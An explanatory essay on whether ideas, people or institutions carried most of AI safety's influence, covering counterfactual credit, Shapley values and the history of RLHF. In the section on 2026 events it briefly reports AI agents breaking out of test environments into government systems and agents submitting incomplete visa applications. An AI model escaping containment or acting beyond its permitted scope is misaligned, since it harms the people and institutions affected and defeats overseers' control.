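# Ideas, people or institutions: which channel has carried most of AI safety's influence

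## What counts as an idea, a person or an institution, and what counts as impact

AI safety is the field that works to reduce risks from artificial intelligence, above all the risk that very capable systems escape human control or help people do great harm. People in the field have written arguments, developed technical methods, trained researchers who took jobs in AI companies and governments, and built organizations. Donors who want to know which of these had the most influence must first decide how to classify each success. When researchers worried about AI risk start a company, that can count as a success for an idea, for a few people or for an institution, depending on how those terms are defined.

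### A short history

As early as 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it stayed docile. Organized work on AI safety did not begin until 2000, when Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, the founders first meant to build a friendly, self-improving AI themselves, and the institute turned to reducing risk later. The Future of Humanity Institute was founded at Oxford in 2005. Its director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, published *Superintelligence* in 2014.

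Elon Musk and Sam Altman backed the founding of OpenAI in 2015. The foundation Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Dario and Daniela Amodei and several others who had left OpenAI started Anthropic in 2021.

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By the end of 2023, the British and American governments had each set up a safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Germany decided to create one on 8 June 2026, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). Many of the field's researchers work at the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and three of the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* in 2023 and 2024 complained that the field had grown too cozy with them.

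### The outcomes to explain

Five outcomes have left enough of a record to study.

- A training method: reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's judgments of its outputs.
- Company rules and laws. A safety framework is a company's published set of rules on which safeguards it will apply at which level of dangerous capability. California has required large developers to publish one since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports.
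- Decisions inside companies, such as whether to release a model, delay it or test it further.
- Government action: the safety institutes, international summits, executive orders. In November 2026, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, record, members of both parties in the US House launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.
- The growth of the field, in people, organizations and money.

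Unlike the other four outcomes, growth in the number of safety researchers matters only if some of the new researchers go on to affect one of those four.

### Three channels and three hard cases

A channel is the route by which AI safety work changes an outcome. An idea is a concept, argument or method that others can use without its author's involvement. A person is a channel when their own judgment or position changed a decision. An institution is a body whose budget, mandate or procedures affect outcomes regardless of who works there.

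Each definition suggests a thought experiment. For an idea, the question is whether others would keep using it if its author left the field after publishing it. For a person, it is whether the impact would change if another competent candidate had the same job. For an institution, it is whether the impact would change if the entire staff were replaced but the charter and budget stayed the same.

The last of these is a demanding standard, and some bodies with impressive names only partly meet it. Britain's AI Security Institute is not a regulator. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee attributes the institute's work so far to voluntary cooperation and access to talent. If people the companies did not know or respect replaced its staff, they would have no legal power to demand access to a model for testing. By the strict definition,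 then, part of what people credit to the institute belongs to the particular people it hired. New York's new oversight office looks more like a full institution, since state law provides for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, whoever runs the office.

A book that recruits people is harder to classify. Suppose an engineer reads *Superintelligence*, joins an AI company and years later persuades colleagues to delay a model. The book conveys an idea, and the engineer is a mediator, a step between the cause and its effect. The classification depends on whether another reader of the same book, in the same job, would have pushed for the same delay. If so, the delay belongs under ideas. If it depended on this engineer's standing or stubbornness, it belongs under people, with the book as an earlier cause. Giving it full credit under both headings would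 count the same delay twice.

A fellowship is an institution that trains people through fixed-term, paid placements in mentored research or policy work. When a former fellow changes a ministry's policy, the channel is the person. The fellowship gets indirect credit, but only for the difference it made to that person's career, so it gets little if the fellow would have reached the ministry anyway. The fellowship itself is the channel when its selection rules or stipends steer what a whole cohort studies. Donors can easily confuse the two because they fund the organization even when the effect comes through a former fellow's work.

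The third case is a company founded by safety researchers, such as Anthropic. Leaving one firm to start another counts as influence by people, because a small group made that decision. Once the company funds a research team year after year, or binds itself to a published framework, it acts as an institution. If competitors copy its methods, the influence comes from an idea. The company's influence therefore has to be classified decision by decision. The staff-swap test is also hard to apply to Anthropic, because nobody has seen the company without its founders. Organizations that closed or changed their mission are better test cases.

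### Counterfactual impact and replaceability

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the contribution. *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, an article by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a bystander who pushes paramedics aside and revives an injured person, but damages the person's spine. The paramedics would also have saved the person's life, without damaging the spine, so the bystander's counterfactual impact is only the spinal injury.

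The same reasoning applies to a researcher who takes a safety job at an AI company. Their impact depends on who would otherwise have had the job and on what the researcher would have done instead.

The comparison should also include other people's reactions. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* gives an example with invented figures. A malaria charity commits $1 million to distributing bed nets, and the Gates Foundation responds by adding $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent elsewhere. It would be wrong to assume, when measuring the charity's impact, that the foundation would have funded the nets anyway, because the charity's commitment moved that money. The charity deserves credit for any good the $400,000 did beyond what it would have done elsewhere, or blame if it would have done more good elsewhere. The same problem arises when a government funds safety research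 because a private donor did so first.

Often the impact of a contribution is that something happens sooner. In a crowded area, as 80,000 Hours points out, someone else would probably have done the same thing soon afterwards. If a testing method would have appeared two years later anyway, its impact is the two years gained, which may matter little in a slow field and a good deal in AI safety.

Replaceability is how readily someone or something else would have done the same thing. Psychologists have measured how much weight people give it. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, distinguish it from how much a person put in and how close the contribution came to deciding the outcome. Each member of the majority is pivotal when a committee votes 6–5 for a policy but not when it votes 10–1, though each casts a single vote in both cases.

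For replaceability, the researchers used the example of a village that builds ships. Every ship needs one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor, and the village has four carpenters, four blacksmiths and two tailors. Suppose each spare craftsperson is free half the time, independently of the others. Without the carpenter who helped, the ship can't be built only if the other three carpenters are all busy, which has a one in eight chance (½ × ½ × ½). Without the tailor who helped, the chance is one in two. So although all three contributed, losing the tailor is four times as likely to stop the ship from being built as losing the carpenter or the blacksmith. In three experiments, participants judged much as this reasoning predicts, holding contributors more responsible the harder they were to replace.

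Those findings are about judgments of responsibility in small scenarios where the experimenters told everyone how many replacement tailors were available. Nobody knows how many people could have replaced a given contributor to AI safety. When people in the field name the colleagues who mattered most, they are probably guessing, in part, how replaceable those colleagues were.

Ideas have substitutes too. The legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the dangers of artificial general intelligence in a 2004 book, and according to a MIRI blog post quoted by Timelines Wiki, his analysis was apparently independent of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had raised a related problem in 1960. Because several people raised such concerns separately, the general idea that an intelligent machine might escape human control would very likely have spread without any one author. Far fewer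 people may have been able to supply a specific method or a detailed policy proposal.

### How large an effect was, and whether it was good

A contribution can matter a great deal and still do harm. 80,000 Hours cites Scared Straight, an American program meant to keep children out of crime. Crime fell among those who took part, but more slowly than in the comparison group, so the program left crime higher than it would otherwise have been.

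AI safety has its own large disputed cases. Concern about safety played some part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Five respondents in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought it was probably bad that the three companies exist. The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan compared the situation to climate activists founding the three biggest oil companies. Another respondent, Jamie Bernardi, thought OpenAI might be positive overall because it let the world get used to AI early. Adam Gleave went furthest, saying that on its record the AI safety community "quite possibly has been harmful for the world."

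Filan and Bernardi can disagree about the value of OpenAI while agreeing that it changed a great deal. Which channel carried the most influence is a question about size, and size is all that most of the evidence can measure. Whether the influence was welcome is a separate question, and the answer depends on what people think the alternative to these companies would have been.

### Events as a rival explanation

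Every change that people credit to AI safety work has a competing explanation, which is that governments and companies were reacting to some event and would have done so whatever anyone had written, taught or founded. The leading candidate for that event is the release of ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that a sample of news outlets published a monthly average of 132 articles about AI before the release and 842 after it. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the launch as a "focusing event", a sudden occurrence that draws public attention to an issue.

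Attracting attention is still well short of changing the law. The European Union is a useful case for examining the gap, because its legislators were already negotiating the AI Act, its general law on AI, when ChatGPT arrived. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) note in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the chatbot's popularity surprised the legislators. The legislators revised the text and added dedicated rules for general-purpose models, which Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* describes as successful adaptation.

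This is not a clear case of influence by an event, because the argument for broader regulation came before ChatGPT. Deccan Herald's *How nations are losing a global race to tackle AI's harms* reports that the body representing member governments had just agreed to regulate general-purpose models when ChatGPT "reshuffled the debate." The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who advised the European Commission, had sent back 20 pages of comments on a draft, objecting that its list of high-risk uses left out most AI systems. It is unclear how far the argument would have got without the chatbot.

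The events of 2026 were more alarming. The Commons committee recounts that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, broke out of test environments and got into government systems. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a June presidential order on voluntary checks of new models as "seemingly" a reaction to cybersecurity risks. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that in October Jay Clayton, who heads a new federal task force on AI, gave an example of why his group was considering mandatory incident reporting. He cited a case in which Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department.

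California's law had required developers to report critical safety incidents since January, months before that summer's trouble, so the trouble cannot have caused that rule. But it may well be why an administration that preferred light regulation began to consider a similar rule.

The content of a rule is also evidence of what influenced it. Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* describes a policy window that opened in 2022, before most of the large-scale dangerous capabilities had appeared, and attempts to legislate for systems that might help bioterrorists or escape their users' control. ChatGPT did neither in 2022, so those worries must have come from elsewhere. Its release can explain why legislators acted in 2023 without explaining why they addressed those particular risks.

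ChatGPT is partly connected to the AI safety field, because it came from OpenAI, and safety was a stated reason for founding OpenAI. Anyone who credits ChatGPT with getting governments to take AI seriously therefore has to decide how much of that credit belongs to the people who worried about AI first.

### The routes that people in the field name

*Big Picture AI Safety* asked its 17 experts to imagine a world in which the AI safety community had prevented a coming catastrophe, and to say what the community had done. Their answers varied widely, and the third column of the table below sorts them by the definitions above.

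| Route to preventing a disaster | Respondents who named it | Main channel |
|---|---|---|
| Technical solutions, such as safety tests and better oversight of models | 8 | Ideas |
| Regulation | 7 (2 others were unenthusiastic) | Institutions |
| A safety mindset and safety tools among AI developers | 6 | Ideas, through people in companies |
| A basic science of AI | 4 | Ideas |
| Slowing AI development | 3 (1 other was opposed) | Institutions |

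Placing the right people in powerful posts does not appear as a separate route, and two respondents criticized it. Holly Elmore, who favors public campaigning, objected to "elite shady back-room deals" meant to gain influence from inside the companies. Richard Ngo thought the field was too focused on acquiring money and positions in corporations and governments.

The counts are minimums, because the interviewer recorded the themes each person raised and did not ask everyone about every theme. Everyone in the sample took the danger of an AI catastrophe at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI took part. The question was about an imagined future success, so the answers are evidence of where experts expected influence to come from, which could differ a good deal from where it had already come from.

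Few of the routes would work through one channel alone. Five of the eight who named technical solutions had safety tests in mind, and such tests are useful either to developers who run them voluntarily or to a regulator who demands them. Bernardi also said that stories about an AI takeover had led to a kind of testing that safety standards would otherwise have lacked. It is hard to divide the credit between a test and the regulator who requires it, because the test prevents little if nobody has to run it and the regulator has nothing to enforce without it.

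## How credit can be divided when each channel needs the others

A safety test and the regulator who requires it are complements, meaning they are worth more together than the sum of what each is worth alone. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, give the example of a farmer who has to clear a lump of hardened magma from her field. It is too heavy for one person, but when her wife comes to help, they can move it together. If each worker gets credit for what changed when she arrived, all the credit goes to the wife and none to the farmer, although the job needed both of them equally.

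Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they ask how much of a disease each cause produces. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, use hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 people per year. The rate is 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke and 12 for those who do both. Without smoking, the last group's rate would have been 3, so smoking accounts for 75% of their cases. Without drinking, it would have been 4, so drinking accounts for 67%. The shares add up to 142% because some cases needed both causes, so removing either would have prevented them.

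Rothman and Greenland describe a dispute over a 1970s paper that attributed as much as 40% of cancer to exposures at work. Critics replied that smoking, diet and alcohol already accounted for most cases, overlooking that a case can have more than one cause. It would be the same mistake to argue that published ideas can have done little for AI safety because people inside companies did so much.

### A worked example

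Suppose an idea, a group of people and an institution together produce a result, such as a rule that makes companies test their models, that reduces risk by 100 units. All the figures below are invented.

| Contributors present | Value of the result |
|---|---|
| Idea alone | 10 |
| People alone | 5 |
| Institution alone | 0 |
| Idea and people | 50 |
| Idea and institution | 20 |
| People and institution | 30 |
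| All three | 100 |

The three are strong complements. Working separately they would produce 15 in total, and together they produce 100.

A contributor's removal credit is the amount that would be lost if that contributor were removed and the others stayed. Without the idea, the people and the institution would still have produced 30, so the idea's removal credit is 70. Without the people, the result would have been 20, so their credit is 80. Without the institution, the result would have been 50, so its credit is 50.

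Those credits add up to 200 for a result worth 100. Each figure is correct for its own contributor, and the only error is adding them. That error is easy to make when three organizations each report their own removal credit to the same donor.

### Averaging over every order of arrival

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 that avoids the double counting. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes a contributor's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random." The calculation covers every order in which the contributors could arrive one at a time, which means six orders for three contributors. A contributor's Shapley value is the average amount that contributor adds on arrival across all the orders.

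| Order of arrival | Idea adds | People add | Institution adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea, people, institution | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Idea, institution, people | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| People, idea, institution | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| People, institution, idea | 70 | 5 | 25 |
| Institution, idea, people | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Institution, people, idea | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| **Average** | **37.5** | **40** | **22.5** |

Every row adds up to 100, so the averages do too.

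The same calculation fits in one formula. Write v for the value of a combination. Then, for the idea:

Shapley value = ⅓ × v(idea) + ⅙ × [v(idea and people) − v(people)] + ⅙ × [v(idea and institution) − v(institution)] + ⅓ × [v(all three) − v(people and institution)]

With the figures above, this is ⅓ × 10 + ⅙ × 45 + ⅙ × 20 + ⅓ × 70 = 37.5. Weisstein explains in *Shapley Value* that each weight is the probability that exactly those other contributors have already arrived. The idea comes first in a third of the orders, last in another third, second after the people in a sixth, and second after the institution in the remaining sixth. The formulas for the people and the institution have the same form.

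Separating what each contributor produces alone from what each combination adds gives the same numbers and shows where the credit comes from. The idea and the people produce 50 together and 15 separately, so combining them adds 35. Combining the idea and the institution adds 10, and combining the people and the institution adds 25. The remaining 15 of the 100 appears only when all three are present. The Shapley value gives each contributor what it produces alone, half of the gain from each pair it belongs to, and a third of the gain that needs all three. The idea therefore gets 10 + 17.5 + 5 + 5, or 37.5, as before.

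So 85 of the 100 points are joint gains, and the rule divides each one equally among the channels needed for it. Equal division is a reasonable convention for sharing credit, but it doesn't show how much each channel actually contributed.

### When one contributor produces another

In the worked example, the idea, the people and the institution are separate inputs. The causal structure is different when a book works by recruiting people, because the recruits are a mediator between the book and its effect.

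Rothman and Greenland give an example with both a mediator and a complement. A head injury permanently damages a person's balance, and years later the person falls on an icy path and breaks a hip. The poor balance is the mediator between the injury and the fall. The ice is a complement, because the fall also needed it but the injury didn't cause it. Giving the head injury and the poor balance full credit as separate causes would count one effect twice.

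If ten people enter AI safety after reading a book, each achieves something worth 6, and the book has no other effect, the total is 60. If none of the ten would have entered the field otherwise, removing either the book or the recruits would lose all 60. A report that credited ideas with 60 and people with 60 would therefore count the same 60 twice.

If four of the ten would have entered anyway, the book's removal credit falls to 36, while the recruits' credit stays at 60. A survey that asks people what brought them into the field measures something close to the 36, if they can judge what they would have done without the book. A study of what the recruits achieved at work measures the 60. Both studies could be accurate, but adding their results together would be wrong.

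A book can start a chain of influence and also complement the work of people later in it. An official who entered the field because of a book may later use its argument to persuade a minister who would have ignored the official's own opinion. The book's effect through recruitment and its effect through the argument then need separate estimates.

### Different questions, different winners

*Unraveling Causality*, a review of methods in epidemiology, distinguishes "what if?" from "why does it happen?" Removal credit answers the first question. Someone who asks why a rule exists may instead want a list of everything the rule needed, and that list doesn't rank one channel above the others.

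People who name one channel as the most influential often mean different things. Some look for a root cause and credit the earliest step, which for AI safety is usually a written argument. Others credit the last step, such as a government signing an order. Rothman and Greenland point out that people call the switch the cause of a light going on because it is usually the last thing to act, though the light also needs power, wiring and a working bulb.

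In the worked example, each channel comes first under at least one reasonable question.

| Question | Idea | People | Institution | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would each have produced alone? | 10 | 5 | 0 | Idea |
| What did each add on arrival, if the idea came first, then the people, then the institution? | 10 | 40 | 50 | Institution |
| What would be lost by removing each? | 70 | 80 | 50 | People |
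| What is each one's Shapley value? | 37.5 | 40 | 22.5 | People |

The removal credits above assume that nothing replaces the missing part, so allowing for replacements could change the order again. Suppose that without the idea's author, someone else would have published a version nearly as good, and the result would have been 90 instead of 100. With good substitutes for the people, the result would have been 70, and with the nearest substitute for the institution, it would have been 60. The losses are then 10, 30 and 40, so the institution ranks first.

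The answer also depends on which factors vary among the cases observed. Rothman and Greenland describe a breed of fowl that develops yellow shanks only when it eats yellow corn. A farmer who keeps several breeds and feeds them all yellow corn sees yellow shanks in one breed and concludes that the trait is genetic. Another farmer keeps only that breed, feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, and concludes that the trait comes from diet. Both have observed correctly, and there is no sensible way to say what share of the color is due to genes.

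Studies of AI safety can go wrong in the same way. The field's main arguments are public, so every government has had access to them. A researcher who compares governments will find that only some had knowledgeable staff or a well-funded agency, and will naturally conclude that people and institutions made the difference. The ideas may have been indispensable in every case, but the comparison can't show this because no government lacked access to them.

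### The case for Shapley values

In *Shapley values*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nuño Sempere (2019) argued that donors should use Shapley values instead of simple counterfactuals. In one example, Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to give. Together they can fund a $2,000 project that does 15 units of good, or each can separately fund a $1,000 project that does 10. If both give to the large project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15 units, because the project needs both donations. Since 15 is more than 10, two donors who each maximize their own counterfactual impact will choose the large project and do 15 units of good when they could have done 20. Shapley values credit each donor with 7.5 units for the large project and 10 for a small one, which favors the better plan.

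Counterfactual credit can also be far too small. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, so the world would have lost very little if either one had been missing, and each gets zero counterfactual credit. Shrinking the credits until they add up correctly doesn't help, because a credit of zero stays zero. The Shapley value gives each of them half. Sempere applies the same reasoning to harm. If ten people each release a copy of a dangerous AI model, and the first release does all the damage, removing any one of them would have changed nothing. The Shapley value assigns each a tenth of the responsibility.

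Under the Shapley value, people who could be replaced get less credit, but they still get some. Sempere considers a job worth 100 at an organization with three equally qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. Any one applicant has a counterfactual impact of zero, but the Shapley value gives the organization 75 and each applicant 8.33. Shapley had found the same split in a market where a pair of gloves sells for $1 and an odd glove is worthless. If one trader has a left glove and three have right gloves, the first gets 75 cents and the others about 8 cents each. In AI safety, an institution that creates a rare post therefore deserves most of the credit for what happens in it if many people could fill it. If only one person could, the institution and that person split the credit equally.

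Shapley's rule also has a mathematical justification, because it is the only one that meets all the conditions Sobolev lists in *Shapley value*. The shares must add up to the total, anyone who contributes nothing must get nothing, interchangeable contributors must get equal shares, and the credit for two results together must be the sum of the credits for each. Because the rule averages over every order of joining, nobody can gain credit by waiting for others to commit and then claiming to have made the difference.

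### What the objections leave standing

Sempere's examples include the value of every combination. Côté and Steuwer object that donors rarely know those values in practice. The farmer knew that two people could move the lump, but reformers who tried to end footbinding in China could not know how many families had to give it up before the rest would follow. The practice had lasted a thousand years but ended within a generation once a large enough minority had stopped.

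We can usually observe only one line of the table, the one in which everyone took part. With three contributors, the other six lines are estimates. With ten, there are 1,023 combinations, too many for anyone to estimate most of them carefully. Small errors can also change the ranking. If the people and the institution would have produced 20 without the idea, rather than 30, the idea's Shapley value rises to 40.8 and the people's falls to 38.3, which puts the idea first. The people's original lead of 2.5 points therefore depends on a guess about what would have happened without the idea.

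Some combinations are hard to imagine, such as a safety institute without staff or without any notion of what to test for. The rule's average still includes the two orders in which the institution arrives first. If the idea had to come first, only two of the six orders would be possible, and the average credits would be 10 for the idea, 60 for the people and 30 for the institution.

The shares also depend on which contributors one chooses to list. Suppose the "people" in the example are a researcher and an official, and neither achieves anything without the other. Listing them separately gives them 26.25 each, which raises the people's share from 40 to 52.5 even though the events are the same. Or suppose nothing would have happened without the release of ChatGPT. Adding the release as a fourth contributor gives it the largest share, 34.6, and lowers the people's share to 26.25.

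Sempere's invented vaccination program shows how credit depends on the way contributors are counted. A charity's reminders lead another 500,000 people to use a government's clinics. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets credit for about 45,000. The charity was much cheaper per vaccination than the government in both cases, which suggests that some comparisons hold when the list of contributors changes, but a close comparison between ideas and people would not.

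Sharing credit for the past is also different from deciding what to do. If Bob has irrevocably paid his $1,000 toward the large project, Alice does 15 units of good by joining him and 10 by going her own way. She should join him, even though an equal split would give her credit for only 7.5. A defender of Shapley values can answer that Bob's payment is now fixed, so he should no longer be counted among those sharing credit, which gives Alice the full 15. That seems right for a single decision. But donors who always treat other people's money as fixed give those people a reason to commit early to whatever they like best and leave someone else to complete it.

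Past credit of either kind is also a poor guide to the value of the next dollar when benefits arrive in large steps rather than gradually, as Côté and Steuwer stress. A campaign just short of its tipping point has achieved almost nothing so far, but a little more money could make it succeed.

The objections are strong enough to rule out using Shapley values to decide which of the three channels has had the most influence. Shapley values can still show when claims of credit add up to more than the whole. Anyone who uses them must also estimate in writing what would have happened without each contributor, and others can then dispute those estimates one at a time.

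### Observations that would separate the channels

Better evidence has to come from cases where one channel was present without another. Three kinds of case would replace guesses in the worked example with something closer to measurement. An idea that spreads without its authors gives an estimate for the idea alone (guessed at 10 in the example). People who leave an institution and continue the same work elsewhere show what the idea and the people can do without the institution (50). An institution that loses its founders shows what it can do with the idea but without the people (20).

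None of these gives a value for the people and the institution without the idea, since nobody can unpublish an idea. The closest substitute is the record of what similar people and institutions were doing before the idea appeared. An idea's removal credit is therefore harder to check than a founder's or an agency's, and estimates of it should have wider margins of error.

The clearest evidence that an idea can work without its authors would be a company or ministry that adopted a method from a published paper and got equally good results without hiring the authors, their students or anyone from their organization. Researchers would have to check for informal contact, because a few phone calls can convey a good deal that the paper left out. They would also have to check whether the adopters had already been developing something similar. If so, the method may still have mattered a great deal,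 but its authors were replaceable, as Newton and Leibniz were, since each developed calculus independently.

Suppose a researcher who persuaded one company to test its models more thoroughly moves to a competitor. If testing then improves at the competitor and declines at the old company, the influence moved with the researcher. If the old company keeps testing and the competitor doesn't change, the old company's procedures or budget probably mattered more. Testing might also continue at the old company and improve at the new one, either because the researcher changed both or because the idea was spreading through the whole industry. Companies that tried to hire the researcher and failed would help to distinguish these explanations, because they had the same interest in hiring the researcher. If their testing improved just as much as the new employer's, the researcher was not the reason.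 Without that comparison, a move proves little, because people who care about safety tend to accept jobs where managers already agree with them.

If an institution keeps its standards after its founders leave, under successors they did not choose, its mandate and procedures probably sustain those standards. The first year or two is weak evidence, since most of the staff the founders hired will still be there. The reason for leaving also matters. A founder who retires because of illness leaves behind much the same institution, but one who resigns in a dispute may be leaving because the institution has already changed, and the decline that follows might have happened even if the founder had stayed. Whether the institution would still refuse something its funders or government badly wanted is hardest to observe, because years can pass before anyone asks.

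## Case histories of two technical methods: learning from human feedback and interpretability

A case history traces one result from its origins to its use, using papers, announcements and participants' memories. It can establish who did what and when, which is enough to rule out some claims of credit, but it seldom shows what would have happened otherwise. Case histories also favor successes, because few people write the history of a method that nobody adopted.

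Two of the field's technical methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its answers), trace back to the same small group. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and two colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which turned general worries about advanced AI into problems that researchers could study in existing systems. Christiano went on to work on RLHF, and Olah on interpretability.

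### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. A program scores what the system does, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Writing that program is often the hard part. Nobody has a formula for a good summary, for example, though most people can say which of two summaries they prefer.

RLHF uses those preferences in place of a formula. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe for a language model:

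1. Developers train the model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it answers a question and doesn't just continue the text.
2. People compare answers to the same question and pick the better one. From their choices, developers train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
3. The language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

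In the second step, developers fit the scores so that they predict people's choices. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

Probability that a person prefers A = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Equal scores imply an even chance that people choose A, and a one-point lead for A implies that 73% would choose it. Chess ratings convert point differences into chances of winning in much the same way.

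The third step needs a safeguard, because the reward model is only an approximation of what people want. Developers subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its original behavior:

Reward = r(answer) − β × log(new probability of the answer ÷ original probability)

A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. If β is too small, the model can drift toward unnatural text that scores well.

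### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Researchers were training systems on human judgments before the safety field took an interest in the method. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes TAMER, a framework Bradley Knox and Peter Stone presented in 2009, in which people reward a learning system and a model learns to predict those rewards. Other academics worked on learning from comparisons, which are easier for people to give than scores.

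*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which most histories treat as the start of modern RLHF, acknowledges that its algorithm took the same basic approach as two earlier papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues, and that its way of questioning people closely followed a third group's. The earlier experiments had used small problems, and one had used simulated people instead of real ones. The team at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to know whether the approach would work with large neural networks at an affordable cost.

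The researchers showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which showed better behavior. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, although the system never saw the true score. With 5,500 comparisons on each of seven Atari games, the method matched or beat ordinary training on some but failed to get past the first level of one. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, for which they had no scoring formula. They supplied that feedback themselves, and they ran each experiment with real human feedback only once, so the results showed that the method could work but gave less evidence of how reliably.

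The idea's main ingredients were already public in 2017. The researchers contributed the belief that the approach would scale. Christiano recalls that most machine learning researchers he talked to before then thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical. Concern about safety gave the team a reason to try, and the paper cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and "Concrete Problems" on the danger of systems that pursue the wrong objective. The companies paid the salaries, but the work needed little of their computing power. Training on an Atari game took one graphics processor about a day and cost about $25, plus $36 of labor at the US minimum wage. A university could easily have afforded that.

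That changed when the work moved to language. Christiano tried a version with an older kind of language model in mid-2017 but didn't find the results promising enough to scale up. Two years later OpenAI had GPT-2, and Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied RLHF to it with comparisons bought from the labeling company Scale AI. After training on 5,000 comparisons, the model wrote story continuations that people preferred to the original model's in 86% of cases. Summarizing was harder, and with 60,000 comparisons the model learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the article, perhaps because some labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. As an institution, OpenAI supplied something few others had, a strong language model and the staff who had built it.

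OpenAI turned the method into a product with InstructGPT in 2022. It trained the reward model on 33,000 prompts and ran the reinforcement learning on 31,000. By then Geoffrey Irving, who had led the first language-model team, had gone to DeepMind, and Christiano had left in early 2021. Jan Leike took over Christiano's team, and Ryan Lowe led the work to put the method into production. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT in November 2022, it said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection.

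The project survived the loss of two leaders, which suggests that OpenAI could replace them once the method worked. But Leike was an author of the 2017 paper, so the company had not yet shown that it could manage without the original group.

### Adoption by companies without the first authors

A better test is whether developers adopted RLHF without hiring the people who developed it. The table lists early and prominent users that Lambert describes.

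| Developer | Work using RLHF | Year | Did an author of the 2017 or 2019 paper work there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | InstructGPT, ChatGPT | 2022 | Yes, including Leike |
| DeepMind | GopherCite, Sparrow | 2022 | Yes, including Irving |
| Anthropic | Early versions of Claude | 2022 | Yes, including Dario Amodei and Tom Brown |
| Meta | Llama 2 | 2023 | No |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron-4 340B | 2024 | No |
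| Allen Institute for AI | Tülu 3 | 2024 | No |

For its first five years, RLHF spread with the researchers who developed it. Meta released Llama 2, which used RLHF, in July 2023, six years after the 2017 paper but eight months after ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success persuaded companies outside the original circle to build RLHF into a major model, which publication alone had not done. Even then, many doubted they needed it. Lambert recalls a popular view that training on good examples was enough, and notes that groups working in the open often couldn't afford $100,000 to $1 million for the data.

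Outsiders soon changed the method as well. Direct Preference Optimization, which a Stanford group published in May 2023, trains the language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. It became popular that autumn, after other groups found settings that made it work well. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a leading model. Developers have added reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. This newer training builds on many of the same techniques.

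### Would someone else have done it?

In early 2023, Christiano defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post on the Alignment Forum, and in a long argument in the comments. He said that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later", and that his group had merely done it before it was commercially important. He expected that Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would otherwise have arrived at RLHF or something equally good.

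The published record partly supports him. Ziegler and colleagues cite Böhm and colleagues, who in the same year learned a reward function for summaries from human evaluations and used it to train a model. Other researchers had already used human ratings to train translation and dialogue systems. But Böhm's group could have read the 2017 paper, so its work is stronger evidence that the 2019 team was replaceable than that the 2017 team was.

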